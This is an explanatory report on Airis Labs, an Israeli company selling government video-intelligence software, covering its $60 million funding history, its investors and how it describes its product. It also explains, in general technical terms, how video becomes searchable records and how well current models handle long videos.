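# Airis Labs: the Israeli defense AI company, its $60 million and its technology

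## The company and its May 2026 announcement

Airis Labs is an Israeli-founded company that sells governments software that analyzes video and photographs. The footage comes from phones, social media, security cameras, body cameras, drones and digital forensics (the examination of devices in an investigation), and the software turns it into records that an analyst can search. On 27 May 2026, the company announced that it had raised $60 million since 2023, including $31 million from a new round led by PSG Equity, an American investment firm.

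Airis has disclosed little else. It says that government organizations around the world use its software, but it has not disclosed its paying agencies or its revenue, according to The Next Web's *Airis Labs comes out of stealth with $60M*. The sources for the company's history are the announcement, interviews in the Israeli press that week and startup databases, and these overlap a good deal. Whole phrases in Globes' *Israeli AI defense-tech co Airis Labs raises $60m* recur in other outlets' articles from the same days, evidently because the journalists worked from one company statement, so a figure that appears in five outlets may have a single origin.

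A startup in stealth operates without publicizing its product or its funding. Seed money is a startup's first substantial investment and usually pays for a small team and an early version of the product. The next funding round is normally a Series A, raised once the founders have something to show customers, and the main round after that is usually a Series B. Growth equity is investment that pays for expansion at companies that already have a product and customers. Companies and their investors choose the round labels, and no regulator enforces them.

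### Founders and early history

Noam Friedman, Amos Lahav and Rotem Abeles founded Airis in April 2023. Friedman is chief executive, and Abeles is chief product officer and oversees development. Lahav runs the US side, and his title varies between general manager for the US and chief business officer. Startupim (2026), a startup database that reproduces entries from the Israeli companies register, lists the date of incorporation as 28 March 2023, which is roughly consistent with an April founding.

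CTech's *The secretive Israeli defense-tech startup that raised $60 million during wartime* gives the fullest account of the three founders. All are in their 40s and previously held senior positions in Israel's intelligence community and defense-technology industry. CTech mentions the Prime Minister's Office, several cybersecurity companies and Palantir, the American data-analysis company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies, but does not say which founder worked where. Ynet News' *Airis Labs exits stealth with $60M* is no more specific. It mentions intelligence roles, Palantir deployments and government sales. The Next Web adds that the wider team includes people from Meta and from Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. The claim that the founders have first-hand experience of intelligence work is therefore plausible, but outsiders cannot check it for each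 founder.

Friedman told Calcalist, CTech's parent newspaper, that the platform began with lessons from the war in Ukraine. The company had seven employees when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Friedman said it had a system in use within days, with help from volunteers from the founders' old units.

Airis then stayed in stealth until May 2026, though some details were public. Startupim opened a profile of the company in July 2023. An early version, *Airis Labs Overview*, gave a street address in Tel Aviv and the company's name for its category, "User-Generated Field Intelligence". It described the software as a weapon against terrorism and did not disclose the total funding. A companion page, *Airis Labs*, named three of the investors.

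Airis Labs also appeared in the press early. In a December 2023 interview for CTech's *Israel perfectly positioned to spearhead a defense tech renaissance*, Yonatan Mandelbaum, a partner at the Israeli venture capital firm TLV Partners, said that Airis Labs was the firm's only defense investment so far. On 13 October 2025, Oracle (2025) announced the second group of companies in its Defense Ecosystem, a program that offers defense suppliers preferred pricing and technical guidance. The release, *Oracle Unveils New Defense Ecosystem Members*, lists Airis Labs first among the new members. By then, anyone following Israeli defense startups could have known that the company existed, roughly what it sold and who some of its backers were, though the size of its funding was the main detail still missing.

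### How the $60 million divides

The announcement gave a total and the size of one round. CTech supplies another piece: before the Series B, Airis raised $11 million in a Series A. CTech also reports that the seed round closed in September 2023 with TLV Partners in the lead, but gives no amount for it. Subtraction fills the gap:

$60 million − $31 million − $11 million = $18 million

The remaining $18 million is presumably the seed round, though the company has not published the figure. This assumes that the total is exactly $60 million, which The Jerusalem Post gives only as an approximate figure, and that the company raised no other money before the Series A. Startupim's *Iris Labs*, a second entry for the same company under a variant of its name, lists a pre-seed round of undisclosed size in April 2023. If that round took place and counts toward the total, the seed round was somewhat smaller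 than $18 million.

There is a little outside support. The investor database behind village.do's *TLV Partners* lists TLV as an investor in an unnamed company's $18 million round on 13 September 2023. The month, amount and investor all fit, but the same database lists TLV in another $18 million round a year earlier, for a company called Noble, so the amount is not distinctive enough to identify the unnamed company. Startupim's *Iris Labs* states that the seed round was $18 million, but that figure may come from the same subtraction.

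The evidence better supports an $18 million seed followed by an $11 million Series A. CTech, which interviewed the chief executive, calls the $11 million the Series A. An $18 million seed would still be unusual, because Airis had only seven employees a month later and startup rounds usually grow from one to the next. Startupim's main entry reverses the two sums, listing $11 million as the September 2023 seed and $18 million as an undated, unlabeled round. That would make a more natural sequence of $11 million, $18 million and $31 million, but the same entry elsewhere calls the $11 million a Series A from June 2024 and gives this Israeli company a Malaysian legal name, so it is weak evidence. In either order, Airis had raised about $29 million before PSG invested.

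### The investors

PSG Equity is the only new investor in the Series B; Globes describes all the others as previous investors. PSG is a growth equity firm, founded in 2014, that invests in software and technology-enabled services and has offices in the United States, Europe and Tel Aviv. *PSG VI $6 billion fundraise and $2 billion continuation fund*, a notice from Davis Polk, a law firm that advised PSG, reports that PSG has backed more than 150 companies and that its sixth North American flagship fund is $6 billion. Even if PSG had supplied the whole $31 million, that would be about half of one percent of the fund.

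Rotem Shacham, the PSG director who led the investment, previously worked at the venture firm Viola Ventures and served in Unit 8200. According to The Next Web, much of the Airis founding team also served in the unit. *Airis Labs* (Chowdhry, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Shacham said the investment was driven by a need across intelligence organizations to bring scattered visual data together.

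TLV Partners has backed Airis longer than any of the other firms, leading both the seed round and the round before the Series B. The Tel Aviv venture capital firm dates from 2015 and focuses on early rounds. Startupim's *TLV Partners* records early funds of $115 million and $150 million. In the December 2023 interview, Mandelbaum said the firm had been looking at defense technology for about a year. He argued that startups in the field should build for defense first instead of serving civilian and government customers with one product. Airis, which sells to governments, fits that preference.

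Eyal Waldman was the company's first investor and sits on its board. He founded Mellanox Technologies, the networking hardware maker that Nvidia bought for about $7 billion in 2020, and is probably the best-known person connected to Airis. Several of the May articles report his view that the founders understand the problem from experience in the field and that competitors would struggle to copy this. He may well be right, but as a shareholder and director he has an interest in praising the company.

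StepStone Group is a much larger, Nasdaq-listed firm that invests in private markets for pension funds and other clients. It reported $245 billion of assets under management at the end of June 2026. Startupim's early profile already listed StepStone among the investors in Airis. According to Davis Polk, StepStone also invested in a $2 billion fund that PSG set up to buy six companies from its own older funds. It is unknown whether that relationship had anything to do with PSG's interest in Airis.

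Redseed Ventures is harder to identify because two firms share the name. The likelier match is the London firm described in Startupim's *Redseed*. Technology entrepreneurs and former partners of the investment firm DST started it in 2015, and it has invested more than $100 million in companies in the US, Israel and Europe. The other firm, described in PipeSeed's *RedSeed Ventures*, is in Milan and invests mostly in Italy and the United Kingdom.

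The remaining participants are Jeff Horing, Yasmin Lukatz, David Chinn and Waldman, who are angel investors (individuals who invest their own money). The announcement did not include the amount each investor in the round contributed.

### Where the accounts differ

Most outlets call the $31 million round a Series B. SiliconANGLE's *AI video analysis startup Airis Labs raises $60M* (2026) calls it a Series A, and Chowdhry's article has Series A in the headline and Series B in the text. Series B is almost certainly correct. Globes, Ynet News, The Jerusalem Post and The Next Web all use it. They may all have taken the term from the company, but the company decides what to call its rounds. CTech also mentions an earlier $11 million Series A, which supports this.

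Sources disagree about where Airis has its headquarters. Ynet News and Chowdhry place it in the Washington, D.C. area, with operations in Tel Aviv. CTech reports that most of the staff work in Tel Aviv and describes the Washington group as additional. The register entry in Startupim is for an Israeli private company with an address on Begin Road in Tel Aviv, but one Startupim page gives Washington as the headquarters and another gives Tel Aviv. These statements are compatible if "headquarters" means the address that the company presents to the American market it wants to enter. For practical purposes, Airis is an Israeli company with a Washington office.

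Ynet News reports 45 employees, Chowdhry approximately 45, CTech 50 and The Jerusalem Post about 50. The difference could come from rounding or from counts on different dates, so the evidence supports only a range of 45 to 50 in May 2026. Startupim's early profile lists 57 employees, and its last logged update was in April 2024. If that figure and date are both correct, the company grew from seven people to 57 in half a year and then shrank. It seems more likely that the figure is wrong or was changed later without being logged.

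### Plans for the money, and events since

Airis said it would spend the new money on expanding its US operations, hiring and product development. SiliconANGLE adds sales and marketing to the list. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company intends to double in size during 2026, which would take it to roughly 90 to 100 people. In Israel it plans to hire mainly for development, product, research, data and infrastructure. It also plans to expand its American office. Airis already takes part in a US Army program for bringing in new technology.

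Startupim's list of managers suggests that Airis Labs had some of the structure for this in place by September 2026. Besides the founders, the list includes Keren Edlund as chief operating officer, Assaf Mushinsky as head of AI, Uri Weil as vice president for global sales, and Gidi Krupnik as acting chief financial officer.

Few public records about Airis date from after the announcement. Startupim reproduces two register entries, which show that Airis amended its articles of association on 22 June 2026 and added a director the next day. The articles set out shareholders' rights and how the company governs itself. Companies often make both changes after a funding round, because a new lead investor may want its own class of shares and a seat on the board. Startupim's listing does not identify the director, so it is only a guess that PSG made the appointment.

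The press does not appear to have reported any contract, product release or further funding round between June and early December 2026. Startupim's entry, last updated on 2 September, still lists the Series B as the latest round and gives 45 employees. That is the only headcount in its series and matches the May figure, so it may have been carried over and is weak evidence of whether hiring is on schedule.

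## What "machine-readable intelligence" from field imagery means

The May 2026 announcement described Airis's product as software that turns unstructured visual data into machine-readable intelligence. Structured data is information in fixed, labeled fields, like the columns of a spreadsheet. A vehicle register has a column for color, so a computer can quickly list every white van in it. Unstructured data, such as free text, photographs, sound and video, has no such fields. A video file mostly stores color values for the points in each frame, and nothing in it marks a group of those points as a white van. Many files also carry a little structured data, such as the recording time, but social media platforms often remove it when someone uploads a clip.

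SiliconANGLE compares the problem to a database without an index. An index lets a program go straight to the right entry, and without one, someone has to go through everything.

Field imagery is video and photographs recorded where events happen, by people, vehicles, drones or fixed cameras. Machine-readable intelligence is a record of what that footage shows, where and when, in a form software can search and combine. According to The Next Web, Airis intends its records for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) as well as for human analysts. This makes errors more serious, because an agent can use a wrong record in later steps before anyone has looked at the clip.

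### One clip as a record

Airis has not published the format of its records, so the example here is invented. A bystander films 40 shaky seconds on a phone in a busy street and posts the clip at 18:05. A white van runs into a parked car just as the phone dips toward the pavement. Two people climb out of the van and run, and a voice near the phone comments on where they went. Software might produce this record:

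| Field | Entry | Observed or inferred | Confidence | Source in the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Van hits a parked car | Inferred | 0.84 | 0:09 (bang), 0:11 (van against car) |
| Place | Market Street, east entrance of the market hall | Inferred | 0.72 | 0:31 (shop sign) |
| Time | Between 17:30 and 18:00 | Inferred | 0.60 | 0:33 (long shadows) |
| Vehicle | White van with "KERY" on its side | Observed | 0.95 | 0:06 |
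| People | Two people leave the van and run | Observed | 0.93 | 0:14 |
| Spoken words | "They went to the station" | Observed | 0.81 | 0:22 |

An entry is observed if a person can confirm it from the frame or the sound alone, and inferred if it also takes reasoning or outside information. The impact isn't visible in this clip, so the collision is inferred from the bang and the van's position two seconds later. The place is inferred by matching a shop sign to a map or other photographs. The time is inferred from the shadows and the hour of posting, and it would be badly wrong if someone had reposted a year-old clip.

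Entries marked as observed can also contain inferences. The voice says that the two people went to the station, but the speaker may be mistaken, so a "direction of escape" field would need a separate, inferred entry. Software that expands "KERY" to "bakery van" has made a guess, probably a good one, and put it where a reader expects an observation. In a blog post about Airis, Oracle describes a sample screen as an AI summary of an image of "an oil export terminal and docked tanker". A docked tanker is visible, but a single picture will rarely show whether the terminal exports or imports oil.

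The event field needs a rule about how far a description may go, and the *TRECVID 2013 Multimedia Event Recounting (MER) Evaluation Plan* (2013) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, contains a useful one. The plan, written for a test of systems that find and explain events in video, defines an event as a complex, directly observable activity in which people interact with other people or with objects at a specific place and time. A camera can record a van hitting a car, but not a "getaway after a robbery", which depends on a motive and on something that happened before the clip began.

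The confidence values need care as well. A value of 0.72 means that the entry is right 72% of the time only if someone has compared the system's past scores with known answers. Uncertainty also accumulates when an analyst combines entries. To report that a van hit a car at the market hall between 17:30 and 18:00, the analyst needs the event, the place and the time all to be correct. If errors in the three entries were independent, the chance of that would be:

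0.84 × 0.72 × 0.60 ≈ 0.36

Real errors are seldom independent. For example, a wrong location would also spoil a time estimate that relies on shadows. But the calculation shows how a sentence based on several entries can be fairly doubtful even when each entry is fairly likely to be correct.

Oracle describes Airis's output as "evidence-linked" and says analysts can quickly validate each inference. With the link to second 0:31 in the last column, an analyst can look at the shop sign and accept or reject the place without watching the rest of the clip. Without a link, the analyst must trust the software or start again from the footage.

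### Airis's name for it

Airis calls its category "User-Generated Field Intelligence", meaning intelligence drawn from all field imagery, including what ordinary people record. Its older marketing focused more narrowly on counterterrorism and user-generated content, meaning material that members of the public make and post online. That pitch appears in Startupim's early profile and in a company listing on Built In, a technology jobs site, with the slogan that Airis turns this content into "the intel you need to stop the next terror attack".

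The announcement, as Chowdhry reproduces it, does not mention terrorism. It lists many sources besides public posts, including "customer repositories", meaning whatever footage an agency already holds. The wider pitch suits a company that, according to CTech, also works with law enforcement and customs agencies. The product may have changed less than the marketing. Friedman told CTech that the requests Airis received after 7 October 2023 concerned footage from drones, field cameras and body cameras, and "even TikTok videos". If his account is right, the company was handling mixed sources from its first months, and "user-generated" described only some of them.

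### The neighboring categories

Airis says its category is distinct from video analytics, open-source intelligence and data fusion. Video analytics software detects predefined objects or events in camera feeds, such as a person crossing a line. Open-source intelligence is drawn from publicly available material. Data fusion combines records from different sources into one account of a place, person or event.

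| Category | Source | Output | Typical user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video analytics | Cameras the customer controls | Alerts, and some search of past detections | Guards and control-room staff |
| Open-source intelligence | Public posts, news, images and records | Assessments with their sources | Analysts and investigators |
| Data fusion | Records that other systems have already made | One combined account | Analysts and commanders |
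| User-generated field intelligence | Field imagery of any origin, public or not | Searchable records linked to footage | Analysts and AI agents |

Airis differs most clearly from data fusion in its starting point, since a fusion system needs records to combine and Airis says it makes those records from raw footage. It differs from open-source intelligence in that much of what it processes is not public. Their purposes can also differ. The maker of a counterterrorism data platform told CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, that it collects what people say and share but deliberately avoids data about individual users and does not try to learn who they are, whereas Oracle lists identifying people among the uses of Airis.

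The boundary with video analytics is the weakest of the three. According to SiliconANGLE, customers can set Airis's software to watch a location for possible dangers, and it shows a feed of incidents, each with a description, place and time. iHLS, an Israeli trade publication, reports that the algorithms analyze movement and pick out objects and unusual events. Established video analytics products do much of this. An Intel brief on one of them, Irisity's IRIS+, lists real-time alerts and "forensic search" of data the software has extracted from video.

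### Four hard cases

Governments have for years used the name "document and media exploitation" for work on material such as videos from phones seized by soldiers or police. These videos seem to be the best case for Airis's term, because the phone's owner filmed them, which makes them user-generated, and they are not public, which puts them outside open-source intelligence. The Department of Defense's *DoD Document and Media Exploitation (DOMEX)* (2011) defines the work as the processing, translation, analysis and dissemination of documents and electronic media that the US government physically holds and that are not publicly available. The definition expressly includes entering the material into a database. *Document and Media Exploitation*, a specification from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets a standard format for encoding such data in XML, a text format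 that labels each item. Oracle's post about Airis uses the old name throughout and calls the product "AI-enabled media exploitation".

The word "user" does not fit footage from a hacked traffic camera, because a city installed the camera and no member of the public chose to record anything. Israeli intelligence reportedly analyzed footage from hacked traffic cameras in Tehran before the assassination of Iran's supreme leader in February 2026. Such footage resembles the usual input of video analytics, except that the people analyzing it do not own the camera. That difference matters greatly in law and politics, but it does not change what software must do to describe the footage.

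A military drone feed is also hard to describe as "user-generated." IARPA's *Aladdin Video*, a program page from the US intelligence community's research agency, distinguishes "unconstrained" clips by "anyone who has a digital camera" from broadcasts and planned surveillance. A drone feed is planned surveillance, so Airis can include it only if "user" means anyone who operates a camera, a definition that would make nearly all video user-generated.

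The fourth case is a public clip that an analyst already tags by hand. The analyst records the event, place and language, producing open-source intelligence. If Airis's software writes the same record, the information is the same and only the labor and time change. Researchers also made such records by hand to train and test software. *The YLI-MED Corpus* (2015) presents a collection of user-generated videos in which annotators marked whether each clip showed one of ten events, which language people spoke in it, and their own confidence.

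Automating the task is not new either. In June 2010, IARPA asked for proposals for Aladdin, a program for fast, accurate search of the huge numbers of video clips that people upload. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack*, a briefing by Adams, lists other IARPA programs that covered geolocation (working out where a picture or clip was recorded), events across several cameras, and face recognition. For its 2012 test, NIST asked for an XML record of the evidence in each clip, including people, objects, activities, text and sounds, with a confidence value for each observation. That is close to the invented record above. *ISOMER* describes an entrant in the 2013 test that searched nearly 100,000 web videos for predefined events and explained its results by objects, actions, scenes, speech and on-screen text.

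### Two products to compare

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells a system called Fusus for real-time crime centers, the rooms (or sometimes laptops) from which police follow live information. Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026) transcribes a talk about it by Charley Moore, a product manager at Axon. A hand-sized box connects to a site's cameras of any make and sends their video to a shared view that can also include body cameras and drones. The box can run AI analysis for cameras that lack it, so officers can search for a car by make and model or a person by shirt color. Moore said Fusus does not perform facial recognition. Businesses can join by signing an agreement on when police may use their footage.

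Moore's main example was a hit-and-run. The victims had a picture of the car, and officers entered its license plate to get alerts and past sightings. A traffic camera near the latest sighting showed the car turning into a parking lot, and officers reached the driver within 20 minutes of the first call. Joining the cameras helped, but the search relied largely on the license plate, and plate readers have long turned plates into searchable text. The bystander's clip in the example above would have been a harder test because it has no readable plate.

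Conntour, a Tel Aviv startup founded in 2024, focuses on search. Its launch statement, Conntour (2026), says that security staff can search live or recorded feeds in ordinary language, using queries such as "a van with a print of fruits on it". Older systems need an operator to choose categories beforehand, so they can't find one person passing a bag to another unless someone has set up that search. PoweredbyAI's *Conntour raises $7M from General Catalyst, YC* adds that the software gives its results a confidence score, which falls when footage is poor. According to the same article, the software can also raise alerts from preset rules, so it still has something in common with older systems.

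CTech's *How Israel's AI surveillance breakthrough in Iran is reshaping global intelligence* (2026) calls Conntour's approach complementary to Airis's. Both companies offer to search large amounts of video without much preparation, but Conntour uses an existing term for its product, calling itself a video analytics platform.

Some of what Airis describes is new, however. Recent AI models can describe events that nobody listed in advance, which the systems in NIST's tests mostly could not do, and Conntour benefits from this as much as Airis does. Airis differs in the range of its sources. Fusus and Conntour start from networks of cameras, while Airis says it puts seized phones, public posts and official cameras into one set of records. An investigator could then connect a van in a stranger's clip with the same van in a police recording. That would be a useful combination of older jobs, though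 its new name, "User-Generated Field Intelligence", is slightly misleading.

### Friedman's shortage argument

Friedman argues for the product by saying that governments have plenty of raw footage but "a shortage of machine-readable understanding". Bob Flores, a former CIA chief technology officer who advises Conntour, made nearly the same argument two months earlier. In his experience, intelligence agencies had enough video sources but struggled to extract what mattered from them.

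The claim about volume is very likely true. The Next Web writes that an investigation of one incident in a city can produce thousands of hours of footage. It gives no source, but even 2,000 hours would take an analyst 250 working days to watch at normal speed for eight hours a day. IARPA, which had no product to sell, described the same difficulty in 2010.

Even when there is plenty of footage overall, an investigation may lack the footage it needs. S2 Underground, a commentator's newsletter and so not a strong source, reports that police looking for a suspect in Providence, Rhode Island, first released a very low-resolution clip, and that the best images then came from residents' doorbell cameras. Better software might have found the doorbell videos sooner if police had already held them, but it could not have added detail that the first camera failed to record.

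The case for agencies buying a product like Airis depends on two more assumptions. The first is that describing the footage is the main obstacle. Oracle's post also lists separate teams and disconnected tools as causes, and agencies can fix part of that by changing their rules on sharing information. The second is that checking the records takes much less time than watching the footage, which depends on how often the records are wrong. An agency that accepts both assumptions still has to choose between Airis, a competitor and its own software.

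Friedman's list of what government AI must understand also mixes different kinds of questions. It starts with what happened, where, and what changed, and the example record shows how software might answer those from footage. It ends with what matters and what requires human judgment, which footage alone can't answer because the answers depend on the agency's goals and what the law allows.

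## How video becomes searchable records

Airis has not published its design, named the AI models in its product or released test results for any part of it. The closest thing to a public outline is a diagram in Oracle's post, which shows separate AI agents for planning, retrieval, entity resolution, inference and reporting around a central "intelligence fabric". Entity resolution means deciding whether two records concern the same person, vehicle or place. The labels suggest that one agent splits an analyst's request into tasks, others fetch footage and link records, and the last writes up the result, though the diagram would fit many other products.

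The reported features are more specific. SiliconANGLE mentions a drag-and-drop tool for finding clips and models that pull details from sound and text, and iHLS adds that analysts can search with a picture as well as with words. Published methods exist for everything on the list:

| Reported feature | Published methods that can provide it |
|---|---|
| Many sources in one system | Decoding, synchronization, matching people and vehicles across clips |
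| Event feed with plain-language descriptions | Object detection, tracking, captioning |
| Alerts for a chosen location | Geolocation, rules, similarity thresholds |
| Clip search by text or picture | Embeddings and nearest-neighbor search |
| Details from sound and text | Speech recognition, on-screen text recognition |

Airis may have its own methods for any of these jobs, but it faces the same difficulties as everyone else, and researchers have measured many of them.

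### From a file to frames

To save space, a video file stores a complete picture only now and then, and just the changes in between. Decoding software rebuilds the complete pictures, called frames. It also converts the many file formats into one and reads any recording time or coordinates that remain in the file. Phones commonly record 30 frames a second, so the bystander's 40-second clip of the white van would yield 1,200 frames.

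Neighboring frames are nearly identical, and running an AI model on each one costs computing time. Most systems therefore take a sample, often one frame a second. For 1,000 hours of footage that gives:

1,000 × 3,600 = 3.6 million frames

At 30 frames a second the total would be 108 million. Sampling avoids processing most of those frames, but it misses anything that happens between two samples. If an event lasts less than a second and starts at a random moment, the chance that a sampled frame catches it equals its length in seconds. A bag that changes hands in half a second has a 50% chance of being caught, a license plate legible for a fifth of a second as a phone swings past has a 20% chance, and a muzzle flash lasting a hundredth of a second has a 1% chance. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 meters between samples, so it can cross a narrow street without appearing in any of them.

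Sampling five times a second would shrink the gap between frames to a fifth of a second and raise the total to 18 million frames. To use less computing, the system could sample fewer frames by default and decode every frame around a sudden movement or noise. In the van clip, the bang at 0:09 would be a good trigger.

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sampling fewer frames from a video hurts multimodal models, which are AI models that handle several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and sound. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with increasing numbers of frames on 30 existing sets of questions about videos averaging at least five minutes. Accuracy rose by at least five percentage points on 18 sets. On nine, it was still rising at the 600-frame limit.

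The size of each frame also matters. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Song and colleagues found that sharper frames helped more than extra frames on 11 sets of questions, while the reverse was true on three. Models often work on shrunken pictures, which can make small text unreadable. If software shrinks a frame from 1,080 pixels high to 224, a license plate 100 pixels wide becomes about 21 pixels wide. That leaves three pixels for each of seven characters, too few to read. A system that needs to read plates and shop signs has to keep the full-size frames for that task.

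### Objects, speech and written text

An object detector is a neural network trained on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around things and named them. For a new frame it produces its own boxes, each with a label such as "van" or "person" and a confidence value. Tracking software then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that 200 boxes become one van moving along a street. A simple tracker relies on overlap:

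overlap = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

A car 4.5 meters long, filmed from the side at 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, moves about 46 centimeters between frames. The overlap is roughly 0.81, so the two detections are easy to link. At one frame a second, the overlap is zero. Tracking therefore needs more frames per second than search does, and a product that offers both probably runs them at different rates.

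Much of the information in an event record comes from tracks, including how many people were present, which way they went and whether a vehicle stopped. But when a bus passes in front of two people, the tracker may lose both and start two new tracks, or swap their tracks. Better trackers compare appearance as well as position, which helps unless the two people are dressed alike.

Speech recognition starts by cutting the soundtrack into very short slices and measuring the strength of each pitch in each slice. A neural network turns that sequence into words, and many systems attach a start and end time to each word. These times allow a record to link "They went to the station" to 0:22 in the video. Other sounds need separate treatment. One method adds up how much louder each band of pitches becomes from one slice to the next, and a sharp peak in the total marks a bang, a burst of applause or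 the start of music.

Software that reads text in video first looks for regions that contain writing, then straightens them and reads the characters. Video has an advantage over a photograph because the same sign appears in many frames. If one frame shows "KERY" and another shows "BAKE", the software can assemble "BAKERY" from letters the camera recorded, which is better evidence than guessing the missing ones.

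### Writing the description

A caption joins these pieces into a sentence or a paragraph. *FLARE* (You, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete pipeline of this kind, built to test video search. The researchers started with 399 internet videos of 10 to 60 minutes, 225 hours in all. Software cut each video wherever the picture changed abruptly. If a clip was still longer than a minute and depended mainly on sound, as in a lecture, a speech recognizer transcribed it and a language model divided the transcript by topic. Other software looked for sudden changes in non-speech sound, and people dealt with any clip that was still longer than two minutes.

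The result was 87,697 clips averaging nine seconds each. One multimodal model then described the pictures in each clip, and another described the sound and merged the two descriptions. Automatic checks flagged doubtful captions for people to correct. Two reviewers rated a sample of the captions that nobody had corrected, and the average was 4.5 out of 5.

That is a good result, but field imagery would be harder. Edited videos can be divided at their cuts, but security footage has none and a bystander's clip is usually one continuous shot. A system for such footage has to divide it by fixed lengths of time or by the movements it has tracked. You et al. also screened their videos for quality, whereas Airis started with wartime footage.

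Once captions have a time and a place, the software can build an event feed mostly by sorting them and merging duplicates. To generate alerts, it also compares each new record with a rule ("vehicle stops by the north gate") or a description written by the analyst, and notifies someone if the match is close enough. A lower threshold for a match raises recall, the share of relevant events that the system finds, but usually lowers precision, the share of flagged events that are relevant. Precision also depends heavily on how rare the event is.

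### Searching by meaning

A word search of captions finds a clip only if its caption mentions what the analyst is looking for. If the caption describes only a white van, a later search for "a vehicle with a dented door" will miss it. Embeddings largely avoid this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, clip or text, and similar items have similar lists. Developers train the model that produces embeddings on a great many pictures and clips, each paired with its description. Training adjusts the model until the embedding of a picture or clip is similar to that of its own description and unlike those of descriptions that don't match.

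The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query *q* and a clip *x*, it is:

cos(*q*, *x*) = (*q* · *x*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*x*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let the query be (2, 1, 0), clip A (4, 2, 1) and clip B (0, 1, 3):

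cos(*q*, A) = 10 / (√5 × √21) ≈ 0.98

cos(*q*, B) = 1 / (√5 × √10) ≈ 0.14

Clip A goes to the top of the results. A search with a picture works the same way, except that the model turns the picture into the query list. The search is fast because the slow part, computing an embedding for each clip, happens beforehand. *TraVEL* (2026) explains that, for driving videos, each clip in the archive already has one stored embedding, so answering a query means finding the stored embeddings closest to the query's.

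Storage is modest. With 768 numbers per frame and two bytes per number, the sampled frames from 1,000 hours need:

3,600,000 × 768 × 2 bytes ≈ 5.5 GB

The footage would take about 1,800 GB at a typical 4 megabits a second. One embedding for each nine-second clip would take about 0.6 GB in total, but a detail visible for half a second may have little effect on the embedding.

A computer can compare a query with all 3.6 million embeddings in well under a second. For millions of hours of video, or hundreds of analysts searching at once, systems use approximate nearest-neighbor search. One version sorts the embeddings beforehand into, say, 2,000 groups of 1,800. It compares the query with the center of each group and then searches only the 20 nearest groups. That takes 38,000 comparisons, about 1% as many as a full search. The software occasionally misses the best match because it is in a group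 that was skipped.

Many systems add a second stage. *VeRVE* (2026) passes the 50 clips with the highest cosine similarity to a slower model, which examines each one together with the query and reorders them. Running the slower model on a whole archive would take far too much computation. It also can't recover a clip that the first stage left out of the top 50.

A study by You and colleagues used its 87,697 clips to measure how often such searches succeed. When the query was a detailed caption, the best model ranked the right clip first 80% of the time. With short queries like those a person might type, that fell to 61%, although the right clip was among the first ten results 90% of the time. An analyst who looks through ten results will therefore usually find the clip, but an AI agent that takes only the first result will be wrong about four times in ten.

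The models were weakest on queries involving sound. The best audio model fell from 73% with captions to 33% with short queries, and the best model for queries that combined sight and sound fell from 66% to 43%. These figures probably overstate the models' performance. The researchers had a language model write the queries and kept only those specific enough to pick out the right clip from its written caption. Each query also had a right answer in the archive. If no clip shows what the analyst is looking for, a similarity search still returns the nearest ones.

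Performance varies widely with the material. In *MVEB* (2026), a broad test of video embeddings, a single model scored from 26 to 99 out of 100 on different collections. The measure rewards placing right answers near the top of the first ten results. The model scored lowest on a collection built around descriptions of sounds and highest on one of sounds and their sources, so even the type of content is a poor predictor of the score. An agency would learn more from a trial on its own footage than from any published average.

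### How well models follow a long video

Search finds candidate clips. Saying what happened in them, and in what order, is harder, and the older tests of this ability are unreliable because a model can score well without following events. Song and colleagues examined 115 sets of multiple-choice questions about video. On 35 of them, a model given no frames was nearly as accurate as one given the full video, because the wording of the questions and answers revealed so much about the correct answers. On another 51, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were in random order.

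Their replacement, also called Video-Index, has 840 questions that could not be answered with these shortcuts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 79.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.5% and human volunteers 55.0%. The best of nine small open models, which anyone can download and run, scored 19.0%. *WeMM-Video* (2026) reports about 38% for larger open models. One of these, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scores 82.5% on Video-MME, a well-known older test, which shows that the older scores can be misleading.

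The comparison is somewhat unfair to the small models. Song and colleagues discarded every question that two small open models could answer, which lowered the scores of models of that type. But the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it.

The strongest systems also had tools for choosing which frames to extract, enlarging part of a picture and going back for another look. Claude Opus 5 gained about 20 percentage points from such tools on the same questions. Choosing frames can also reduce processing. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes an agent that scored 85.1% on the long videos in Video-MME with an average of 52 frames, close to the best models that use far more. Because older tests such as Video-MME are weak, that result is better evidence of efficiency than of understanding.

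This makes Airis's undisclosed choice of model important. Oracle advertises the product for government clouds that have no outside connection. A commercial model that normally runs on its developer's servers would be unavailable there unless the developer or cloud provider installed a copy. If Airis has to rely on open models there, its customers doing classified work could get noticeably weaker analysis than a company with an ordinary internet connection. A specialized model trained on the right footage might close some of that gap. Friedman told CTech that the company's AI is built on real operational data, but he did not describe the training.

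The three leading systems on Video-Index all did worse on videos longer than ten minutes, although GPT-6 Astra declined the least. Finding the moment when something happens seems especially hard in long videos. In one comparison in *OmniCompass* (2026), all ten models were worse at this on videos of at least five minutes than on videos under 90 seconds. The long and short videos also differed in content, so length may not be the only cause.

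In a starker example, *HeiCo-FOCUS* (2026) tested ten models on recordings of surgery. On questions about when something happened, their average accuracy was 26.9% for short segments and 12.6% for whole procedures. Surgery looks nothing like street scenes, and the models were not surgical specialists, but the finding is still directly relevant to Airis's "evidence-linked" records. A link to 0:31 is useful only if the shop sign appears at 0:31. If a link into a three-hour recording is wrong, the analyst has to search the recording by hand.

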